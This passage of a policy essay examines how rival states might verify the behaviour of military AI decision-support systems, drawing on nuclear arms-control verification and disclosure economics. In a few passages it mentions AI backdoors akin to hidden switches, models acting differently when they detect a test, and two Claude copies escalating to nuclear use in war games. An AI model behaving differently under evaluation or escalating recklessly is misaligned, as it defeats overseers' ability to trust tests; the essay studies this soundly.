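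Arden may also hope that uncertainty will deter Belmark. The United States has long avoided saying exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, partly so that China cannot plan around the answer. But uncertainty about Arden's system also gives Belmark's leaders a reason to fire early during a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman cast doubt on a famous example of deterrence by ambiguity, the claim in many accounts that Saddam Hussein let the world suspect Iraq of having banned weapons in order to deter Iran. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this and ample evidence against it.

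Finally, a government may fear what a test would show. Arden's own engineers may not know how the system behaves under a deadline, and a failure would alarm allies as well as Belmark. British ministers had a similar worry in the early 1930s, when the great powers discussed inspections of their armed forces. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. Ministers feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

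Officials may call information about a system's behavior a military secret when it is mainly embarrassing. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. This distinction matters because better test procedures can protect a sensor's secrets but cannot keep a bad result from embarrassing a ministry.

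### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely agree to limit their arms when arming is expensive for both sides. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation. A state could admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious, but those inspectors would also see other things.

In their model, one state can secretly arm. Its rival can tolerate this, respond with war or an arms race, or offer concessions in return for restraint. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring. A deal then has to meet two conditions:

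- Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. This sets a minimum level of openness.
- Monitoring must not help the rival so much that it would rather attack, or start an arms race, than keep the deal. This sets a maximum.

If a deal requires more monitoring than the states will accept, no deal is possible, even though both would save money by making one. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

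In an invented example, keeping an agreement is worth 30 units to Belmark, and attacking without access to Arden's system is worth 10. For every 10 percentage points that access adds to Belmark's chance of detecting a dangerous system, it also reveals enough about Arden's sensors to make attacking worth 5 units more. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, attacking is worth as much as keeping the agreement, so Arden should allow no more than that. If Belmark needs at least a 60 per cent chance to be reassured, the two cannot agree. A test that revealed half as much about the sensors would raise the maximum to 80 per cent, and any level between 60 and 80 would satisfy both.

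Iraq shows how badly a rival can misread a refusal. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow at the time, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had the task of concealing weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Office also guarded him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

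The same theory explains why the great powers managed to limit battleships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Spies could count battleships under construction, so no state had to admit inspectors. Checking limits on land and air forces would have required inspections that Britain refused. The arms races in the three settings that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending resulted from this trade-off.

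Inspecting a decision-support system raises the same problem as inspecting Saddam's palaces, because the evidence Belmark wants sits next to Arden's most sensitive secrets. AI systems are also harder to verify in one respect, since Belmark could have complete access to Arden's model and still not know what it would advise in an unfamiliar crisis. Belmark might therefore never reach the minimum level of assurance, even if Arden had no secrets. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, assume that a rival with enough access could always tell whether a state was cheating. Software does have one advantage over a weapons factory, which is that a sealed machine can inspect it and release only a single agreed answer, while a human inspector would remember whatever else they saw in the building.

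### How doubt can grow

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that attempts to manage this trade-off can make it worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Each side would fear that the monitoring data could reveal other things, such as how fast it can mobilise its chips, so it would restrict the data. The restrictions would leave doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the original fear of spying.

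Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because the AI tools that would detect a forbidden training run could also draw conclusions about permitted activities from the same data. A state would have to consider what its rival might infer from stored records years later, using tools that don't yet exist. In Daley's view, technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable positions, but politicians decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in the 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban.

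Arden and Belmark could easily fall into this cycle. If Arden allowed only one yes-or-no answer for each version of its system, sceptics in Belmark's parliament could object that a yes might hide a weakness in one kind of crisis. They could then demand separate results for radar alarms, naval clashes and cyberattacks. Arden's security service would realise that these results, collected over 20 versions, would show where the system was weakest. It might respond by cutting the number of tests, which would make the sceptics more suspicious.

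Daley's argument is about an agreement that nobody has tried, and demands for access do not always increase. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, but asked for less after realising that it could not accept the same inspections of its own. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Belmark, too, would probably demand less if Arden could demand the same in return.

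Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle. The first, which he calls filterability, is to separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what its rival collected and kept. The second is to have a panel that both sides trust test each supposed loophole, so that a demand for more access has to rest on evidence. Neither would remove political opposition. If Belmark's sceptics oppose any agreement with Arden, they can reject the panel too.

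### When silence looks guilty

An older argument in economics suggests that cautious states should disclose after all, if they can prove, at no cost and without revealing anything else, exactly how their systems behave. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under a range of conditions, people who can prove what they know will end up acting as if everyone had revealed everything. Economists call this result unravelling, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises it.

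In a simple example, Arden's system recommends escalation in 1, 5 or 20 per cent of ambiguous crises, and Belmark thinks each rate is equally likely. If Arden stayed silent whatever the rate, Belmark's best estimate would be the average, about 8.7 per cent. Arden would therefore publish a rate of 1 or 5 per cent, because either would look better than that estimate. Belmark would then conclude that a silent Arden must have the 20 per cent system, so silence would reveal the worst rate as clearly as a published test would.

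The result changes if disclosure has drawbacks. We can measure these in the same units as the benefit, which is the number of percentage points by which disclosure lowers Belmark's estimate. The largest possible gain is 19 points, for a state with a 1 per cent system that Belmark would otherwise take for a 20 per cent one. If the drawbacks exceed 19 points, no state discloses, and Belmark learns nothing from silence. In this example, disclosure already stops once they exceed 15 points, because the state with the 5 per cent system then gains too little and stays silent. Its silence lowers Belmark's estimate for silent states, so the safest state no longer gains enough to disclose either.

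At lower costs, several outcomes can be stable, meaning that no state would do better by changing its decision. At a cost of 10 points, all three outcomes in the table are stable.

| Which states disclose | What Belmark infers from silence | Gain from disclosing with a 1% system | Gain from disclosing with a 5% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with 1% and 5% systems | 20% | 19 points | 15 points |
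| Only those with a 1% system | 12.5% | 11.5 points | 7.5 points |
| None | 8.7% | 7.7 points | 3.7 points |

Whether states disclose depends on how Belmark interprets silence, and either of two interpretations would prove correct. If Belmark takes silence as a sign that a state's system is dangerous, both safer kinds of state will disclose despite the drawbacks, and only the least safe kind will stay silent. If it treats silence as normal, no state will disclose.

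Belmark can badly misread another state's secrecy if it misjudges how much openness would harm that state. American officials interpreted Iraq's obstruction as if Saddam had little to lose by opening his palaces to inspectors. Had they understood the danger he saw in inspections, they would have had much less reason to infer that he was hiding weapons.

A state may also stay silent because it cannot prove its rate. If half of all states cannot, whatever system they have, the average rate among silent states is 11.5 per cent instead of 20. At present no state can prove how its system will behave in a real crisis, so Belmark should infer little from Arden's silence about that. Belmark would have more reason for suspicion if Arden refused a cheap test that revealed almost nothing else.

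Even an honest test result can lose value if Arden might have run other tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a sender that first runs a public test and can then run more tests secretly and publish only the results it likes. A middling public result is open to doubt, because the audience expects a sender with more good news to publish it. If the agreed test left Belmark only half convinced and Arden published nothing further, Belmark might suspect Arden of hiding a failed second test. This problem does not arise if the first result persuades Belmark to stand down completely, because Arden would gain nothing from further good news.

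In their model, the problem disappears if the audience knows how many extra tests the sender could have run. The sender can then run uninformative tests until it reaches that number and publish all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. Arden could not easily do this, because anyone with a copy of the AI model can test it thousands of times. The two states would do better to agree on one demanding test than to rely on several weak ones.

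Unravelling also assumes that a cautious state wants its rival to know how cautious it is. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines senders that would lose if the other party knew everything about them. The effects of disclosure are then hard to predict, and being able to prove something can leave the sender worse off than having no evidence. Arden could be in this position if proof of its restraint would lead its rival to send more patrol boats. If a new verification tool became available, Arden would have to either use it and face more boats or decline and look guilty.

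### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, study a solution to this problem. In their example, two countries dispute a territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second is also vulnerable at one of two locations, but the first doesn't know which. The first might gain 10 units by attacking the right location and lose 15 by attacking the wrong one. If it guessed, it would lose 2.5 units on average, so it doesn't attack.

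An inspection would prove that the second country's army was strong, but it would also reveal where the army was vulnerable, so a strong country refuses one. If the first country is confident enough that it faces a weak army, it makes an offer that a strong country will reject, and the two fight a war that reliable information could have prevented.

The proposed solution is for each country to commit itself through a device, such as a computer program, that takes the other's device into account. If both countries submit the agreed devices, the devices exchange the secret information and carry out an agreed settlement, which can include leaving the vulnerable point alone. If one country submits anything else, the other's device reveals nothing to it and follows a policy designed to punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that leaves each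 side at least as well off as it would be under punishment. This includes outcomes in which the countries waste nothing on war.

They present this as an upper limit on cooperation between parties with powerful tools for commitment, not as a plan for present-day states. Arden needs the commitment to bind Belmark's leaders as well as its software. As *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes, parties generally cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. Belmark's program might commit to ignoring Arden's weak sensor, but Belmark's generals could still order an attack on the sensor.

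In a simpler version, Arden and Belmark could both load their systems into machines at a neutral site that release both test results or neither, so that Belmark could not collect Arden's result and then withhold its own. Either government could still use the results once they were released, so the exchange would be safe only if the results contained nothing worth exploiting.

### Proving that a system is dangerous

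Some states might want to prove that their systems would escalate rather than show restraint. If Arden threatened nuclear retaliation for the seizure of an islet, Belmark might doubt that any leader would carry out such a self-destructive threat. A computer programmed to launch would do so automatically. Automation could therefore commit a leader more firmly than a public promise does. Such a state would have to advertise its system, because a secret one would not deter anyone. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) quotes the scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove* making the same point about a doomsday machine.

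Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

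In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

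The third survey covered 117 members of the British parliament, who saw both versions in random order. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely in each, at around 39 per cent, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from a computer, but they did not test either explanation.

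*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), also compares explicit threats with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after an explicit threat. Among the politicians, the estimated chance of nuclear use rose only from about 34 to 39 per cent. This is some evidence that ambiguity deters less than a clear threat. But the explicit threats also made the public more afraid of Russia and more willing to spend heavily on defence, so a state that makes them may face a stronger opponent later.

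The experiment is weaker evidence on whether Arden could prove that its system was dangerous. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on, so they never had to decide whether Russia was bluffing. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects meaningful but modest. It expects states to keep the source code of such a system secret in case an enemy finds a weakness, and points out that any advantage from automation would tempt states to pretend they had automated. A cautious Arden could, for example, stage a demonstration with a deliberately reckless model.

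Decision support would also be a weaker threat than automatic launch, because an officer can reject the advice. A leader who wanted to look committed would gain little from showing that the system gave aggressive advice, and could frighten Belmark into striking first. In one of Payne's games, two copies of Claude treated each other's threats as credible and escalated rapidly to nuclear weapons.

The possibility that states gain from looking dangerous still complicates the unravelling argument. If they do, a state with a 20 per cent system will want to prove it, and its rivals will take silence as a sign of a lower rate. Belmark can therefore infer little from Arden's silence unless it knows which reputation Arden wants. Arden may even want both, with Belmark believing that Arden's system recommends retaliation after a real attack and patience after a false alarm. These claims are compatible,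 and deterrence works best if Belmark believes both, because it then expects retaliation if it attacks and doesn't fear that a false alarm will lead Arden to strike while it waits.

### When both sides gain

Neither state wants weather rockets to start a nuclear war. Suppose war would do Arden 100 units of damage, and evidence of restraint would reduce the chance that Belmark strikes by mistake from 5 to 2 per cent. The evidence would then reduce Arden's expected damage by 3 units. Arden gains by disclosing it if Belmark could do less than 3 units of damage with whatever else it learns from the disclosure. Belmark gains too, since a mistaken strike would bring retaliation.

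That shared interest is weaker when one side benefits from the other's fear. A state with weak conventional forces may rely on the threat of nuclear escalation for protection, and a state planning to seize territory may want its rival to doubt that resistance is safe. Daley makes a similar point about AI competition. Two states may each want warning of the other's progress if neither expects a small lead to last, but a leader that expects a decisive advantage has no reason to give warning.

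The same two states can therefore want openness on one question and secrecy on another. Arden would benefit if Belmark knew that its system waits for a second sensor before recommending a nuclear strike, provided that Arden's missiles could survive the wait and Belmark could not easily blind the sensor. Arden can make that disclosure safer by protecting its launchers and adding sensors. But Arden would lose if Belmark knew how many patrol boats the system tolerates before recommending a response. It has good reason to keep that number secret even from a rival it believes to be peaceful, because the rival's government may change.

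## What does arms-control verification teach?

Nuclear rivals have argued since the 1950s about how to check a claim without exposing related secrets. Several of their agreements involved parts of Arden's problem, and a few solved them, though none concerned software that gives advice.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Experts from both sides had just concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, traces how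 many visits each side proposed. The Americans first wanted about 20 a year, enough to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later considered eight to ten enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered as few as five. When the Soviets offered any visits, they offered two or three.

By April 1963 the two sides were only four inspections a year apart, at three and seven. The original American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year, which allows a rough estimate of what each number of inspections would have achieved. The table assumes that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they reach the site.

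| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better, but even 20 visits would probably have missed a single test. The two governments were therefore bargaining over how much risk of being caught a cheat should face, rather than over proof.

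The Soviet Union was protecting secrets that had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and he complained that the West wanted to send in spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. According to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and leave the details for later, while the West would not agree to a number until it knew how an inspection would work. Arden and Belmark could easily reach the same impasse, because they can't know what "one test a year" would involve until they agree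 who writes the scenarios.

Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections on 15 July 1963, according to an *Editorial Note* from the U.S. State Department. Three weeks later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but it also made underground testing routine, and the arms race continued through those tests. If states limit only the activities they can verify, they may shift their competition to others.

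### Counting warheads through a sealed canister

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

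They solved this by counting neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter from an official history of the American inspection agency, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited one base of each kind and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters, while Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These readings became the benchmarks for later inspections, in which the team measured only the outside of each canister and both sides recorded the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened.

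A tolerance of 50 per cent was enough because the permitted and the forbidden missile gave very different readings. Suppose that one warhead gave 100 counts a minute and three gave about 300. Any reading between 50 and 150 would then indicate a single warhead, and nobody would need a more precise figure that might reveal something about its design. Similarly, Belmark should look for questions about Arden's software that a cautious system and a dangerous one would answer so differently that a rough test could tell them apart.

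*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that this was the treaty's only provision dealing with the nuclear parts of the weapons. Verification consisted mostly of counting missiles and watching the two sides destroy them. Each country carried out all 60 short-notice inspections it was allowed in the first three years, and by the end of May 1991 both had eliminated every missile they had declared.

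The treaty still failed. Its inspection rights lasted 13 years and had expired by the time the United States accused Russia of building a new banned missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) summarises the American finding that Russia had a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Neutron counters would not have helped, because the dispute was about the missile's range.

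### How a secret warhead can yield a yes or no

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on a harder measurement problem. Under their Trilateral Initiative, the IAEA would monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons to make sure it was never used in new ones. Some of the plutonium was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape and exact composition were secret. Both countries had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other states build nuclear weapons, so they could not let international inspectors see these details.

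They turned to an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only an agreed answer. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design. In outline, a measurement would go like this:

1. The host places a closed container in a shielded chamber that lets no signals in or out.
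2. A gamma-ray detector records the energies of the radiation. Each isotope has its own pattern, so the computer can tell whether plutonium is present and work out *r*, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
3. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive in bunches. These come mainly from plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split by themselves, and they give its mass, *m*. The mass of the two isotopes together is then *m + m/r*.
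4. The computer asks three questions. Is there plutonium? Is *r* below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material? Is the mass above an agreed threshold?
5. Only a yes or no crosses a one-way link to the inspectors' display.

Suppose a hypothetical container has 120 grams of plutonium-240, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.06. It then holds 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 2,120 grams of plutonium in all. If the threshold is 500 grams, the inspectors see a yes and learn that the container has more than 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it has 2,120.

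The rest of the machine is designed to keep that number secret. The computers have no hard drives and store the measurements only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the inspection, so a yes does not prove that the object is a warhead. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* explains that the three parties considered trying to confirm that an object was a warhead, but decided against it because the security problems would be far greater. They chose a less impressive claim that they could check. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, says the partners judged this enough for their purpose, which was to take the material out of military use.

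### Why both sides must trust the instrument

The host must be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, a check that *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007) calls certification. The inspectors must be sure that its answer is true, which the paper calls authentication. Either check can fail in unexpected ways. For example, a machine that finishes quickly reveals that the object inside is strongly radioactive, even if it displays only a yes.

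Authentication is harder, because the inspectors cannot see the data behind the answer. They can test the machine on unclassified plutonium and see the full readings, but Tolk warns that such tests will not detect a "hidden switch" that makes the equipment behave properly in tests and give altered results in real use. AI backdoors pose the same problem in a much more complex system. As safeguards, Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously, inspecting all the source code, and choosing some machines at random to take apart in a trusted laboratory. The inspectors must take a machine apart before it has measured a secret object, since the host may never let them open it afterwards.

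Langner and colleagues added another protection. Their machine has an open mode, in which inspectors see everything, and a secure mode, in which they see only the answers. The circuits that control the mode are separate from those that make the measurement, so the measuring equipment cannot behave differently depending on the mode. Nobody knows how to build an AI model with that property. A model processes its whole input, and any clue in it may reveal that the model is being tested.

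Even so, two early prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode also hid the diagnostic information. If a sealed test of Arden's system gave an odd result, the two sides could expect the same difficulty in finding the cause, and the software would be far more complicated.

Russia and the United States ended the initiative in 2002 without putting any plutonium under the new system. Shea blames politics, especially the change of government in both countries, and quotes the working group's conclusion that it had found no technical obstacle. That conclusion seems a little generous. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna disarmament research centre VCDNP, reports that Shea himself later listed authentication of the instruments among the unresolved issues. Engineers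 continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no treaty has used it.

Britain and Norway approached the trust problem by jointly designing a simple, battery-powered barrier, and each country built a prototype (Hoibraten 2011). The device showed a green light for yes and a red light for no. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons and was not allowed to learn anything about them, the team began with radioactive cobalt as a stand-in, which the UK government says let the participants discuss every technical problem freely. They later tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in the field.

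Britain and Norway also rehearsed an inspection. In December 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons laboratory that represented a fictional nuclear state called Torland. The hosts were told to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and would not say how the containers were made. The Norwegians left unsure what the building was for and unable to judge whether the hosts might fool the radiation detector, even though the two countries were allies and both wanted the exercise to succeed.

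Norway and the United Kingdom therefore distinguish trust, which concerns another state's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. A state can deeply distrust its rival and still be confident that it would notice the rival cheating. They add that friendly, familiar hosts can lead inspectors to mistake trust for confidence. A helpful Arden engineer would mostly build Belmark's trust, when Belmark needs confidence.

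### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no verification regime. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Talks have since resumed, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations, including some on verification, for a 2027 conference. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on 7 December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance.

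*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers an explanation that applies beyond biology. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone can't be what prevents agreement. The paper looks at two other features: how easily an outsider can distinguish the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and each inspection exposes more that has nothing to do with the treaty when the technology is widely integrated. Arms control is therefore hardest when both conditions hold. This is the same conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, traced to the physical nature of the technology being inspected.

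Missile silos are easier to verify than biological facilities because they are large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it is full of commercial secrets. Daley adds that the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention also failed because of ordinary disputes over biodefence and export controls. A difficult technology makes agreement less likely, but the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that agreement is still possible, since it sends inspectors into civilian chemical plants.

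Decision-support systems look more like fermenters, which have both civilian and military uses, than like missile silos. The model that ranks strikes for Arden may also draft letters for its tax office, so finding a copy of it doesn't show that it has a military use. In the command post, the model is connected to Arden's most secret sensors, so inspecting it there could expose them. Belmark would also be asking for more than the biological convention requires, because it wants to know what the system will do, while a weapons inspector checks only what a factory has made.

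### Testing together before there is a treaty

Diplomats failed to ban underground nuclear tests in 1963, but scientists kept working on how to detect them. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments wanted a complete ban, they could build on a system their own experts had tried out. They opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

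The seismic work is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI, because the experts did not need their governments to trust each other first. Seismic stations also revealed few secrets. Daley suggests a similar effort for AI, in which government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists test what candidate verification systems can detect, how much sensitive information they leak and how quickly they give warning. It could begin with unofficial exercises. But the seismic work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need short cycles that participants revise as they go. Earthquakes were the same kind of event in 1995 as in 1976, but a method tuned to this year's AI models may not work on the next ones.

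The superpowers went further in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They wanted to settle how to enforce a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. According to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018), the scientists measured how quickly the blast crushed a cable near the device, and calculated the explosion's size from that speed and the local geology. These few days of joint measurement helped end a dispute that reports and accusations had prolonged. Experts then agreed on extra verification measures, and the United States ratified the treaty in December 1990, 16 years after signing it.

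Arden and Belmark could borrow this order of events by starting with open models, where a failure would embarrass nobody.

### Sharing warnings as they happen

The radar warning in the strait has a close historical parallel. In January 1995 Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and the alarm went to Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

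Four years later, the year-2000 computer changeover raised fears that warning systems might fail or show attacks that weren't happening. The United States and Russia set up a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. From late December 1999 until mid-January, officers from both countries sat there together, monitoring information about missile launches from American warning systems, with direct lines to their own commands. The United States protected its satellites by sharing processed information instead of raw data. The changeover passed without a nuclear scare, so nobody knows how the arrangement would have worked in a crisis.

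In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a permanent version of the temporary centre in Moscow, called the Joint Data Exchange Center. Both countries would contribute reports from their warning systems, such as a missile's launch time, launch site and heading. It never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and liability for accidents, and relations between them worsened. The permanent centre needed a legal agreement that could survive a decline in relations, whereas the temporary one had needed little more than a room, some screens and telephones on an existing base.

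A centre like this would make Arden's software less likely to receive a false warning, but it would not show Belmark how the software ranks its options. A Belmark officer in the room could say within a minute that the four objects were weather rockets, and Belmark's launch data would support that. Arden would still have to consider that an attacker would say the same and could feed the centre false data. If the alarm were an honest mistake, though, the centre could save several of the eleven minutes.

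### Where the analogy breaks down

Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main model for military AI, partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers checking on each other. Most of that record concerns objects, counts and past events.

| Case | What inspectors would establish | How the host could change the answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban inspections | Whether a past tremor was an explosion | It could not |
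| INF neutron counts | Whether a canister held one warhead or three | By moving large missiles |
| Trilateral Initiative | Whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium | By breaking a seal |
| Year-2000 centre | Whether someone had just launched a missile | It could not |
| Arden's claim | What software will advise in a future crisis | By loading another file |

Arden's claim differs from the others because it is about the future and because what it describes can change in seconds with no outward sign. The 1994 detargeting agreement had the second weakness, and nobody tried to verify it. A model may also act differently because it detects the test, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

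Arms control mostly avoided predictions. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-20 missiles, so nobody had to predict what Soviet leaders would do with them in a crisis. States could similarly limit the actions that bad advice from a decision-support system can trigger. But those limits apply to weapons and procedures, so Belmark would learn nothing from them about the advice itself.

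In nuclear verification, the closest match to Arden's software may be the information barrier rather than the warhead. Inspectors have to decide whether the barrier's computer, which they cannot watch, will behave in use as it did in tests. They addressed this by making the computer as simple as possible, removing every function it didn't need and reading all of its code. A large AI model is far more complex and harder to inspect. But the advice to keep things simple still applies to everything around the model, including the program that scores a test and the device that displays the result.

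Software is easier to verify than missiles in one respect. Inspectors have to sample missiles because two of the same type may differ inside. Files with the same hash are identical, so whatever Belmark learned about one copy would hold for every other copy running with the same settings.

Daley objects to the comparison for a different reason. Some nuclear agreements worked because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's retaliation, and there may be no such basis for restraint in the AI race. This is a serious problem for agreements about training AI models, but a less serious one for Arden and Belmark, because their claim concerns a nuclear crisis in which each can still destroy the other, regardless of which has the better software.

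### How much certainty is enough?

Almost none of the verification successes described above delivered certainty. Politicians decide how much doubt to accept, a point Daley takes from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification. She argues that instruments alone cannot settle what counts as "adequate". In the test-ban talks, conservative senators had demanded an ironclad system, but Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would run more risk without a treaty than with an imperfectly verified one. Kennedy's own officials could not agree on the number of inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

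Opponents can also use a real uncertainty to block any agreement. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity makes the tremor much weaker. Critics of a test ban assumed that a cheat would find the ideal cavity and leave no other trace, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging one in secret, and the physics did not settle the dispute. Politics can also push towards more inspection. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the INF Treaty needed on-site inspections mainly because years of official accusations had persuaded Americans that nothing else would be enough.

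American officials have long used a more practical standard, which the New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls the Baker-Nitze test. Verification is good enough if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Trilateral Initiative's working group applied similar reasoning when it decided how many containers inspectors should sample. It treated the diversion of 1 per cent of the monitored plutonium as a possible sign of strategic change, and accepted that smaller losses could go unnoticed.

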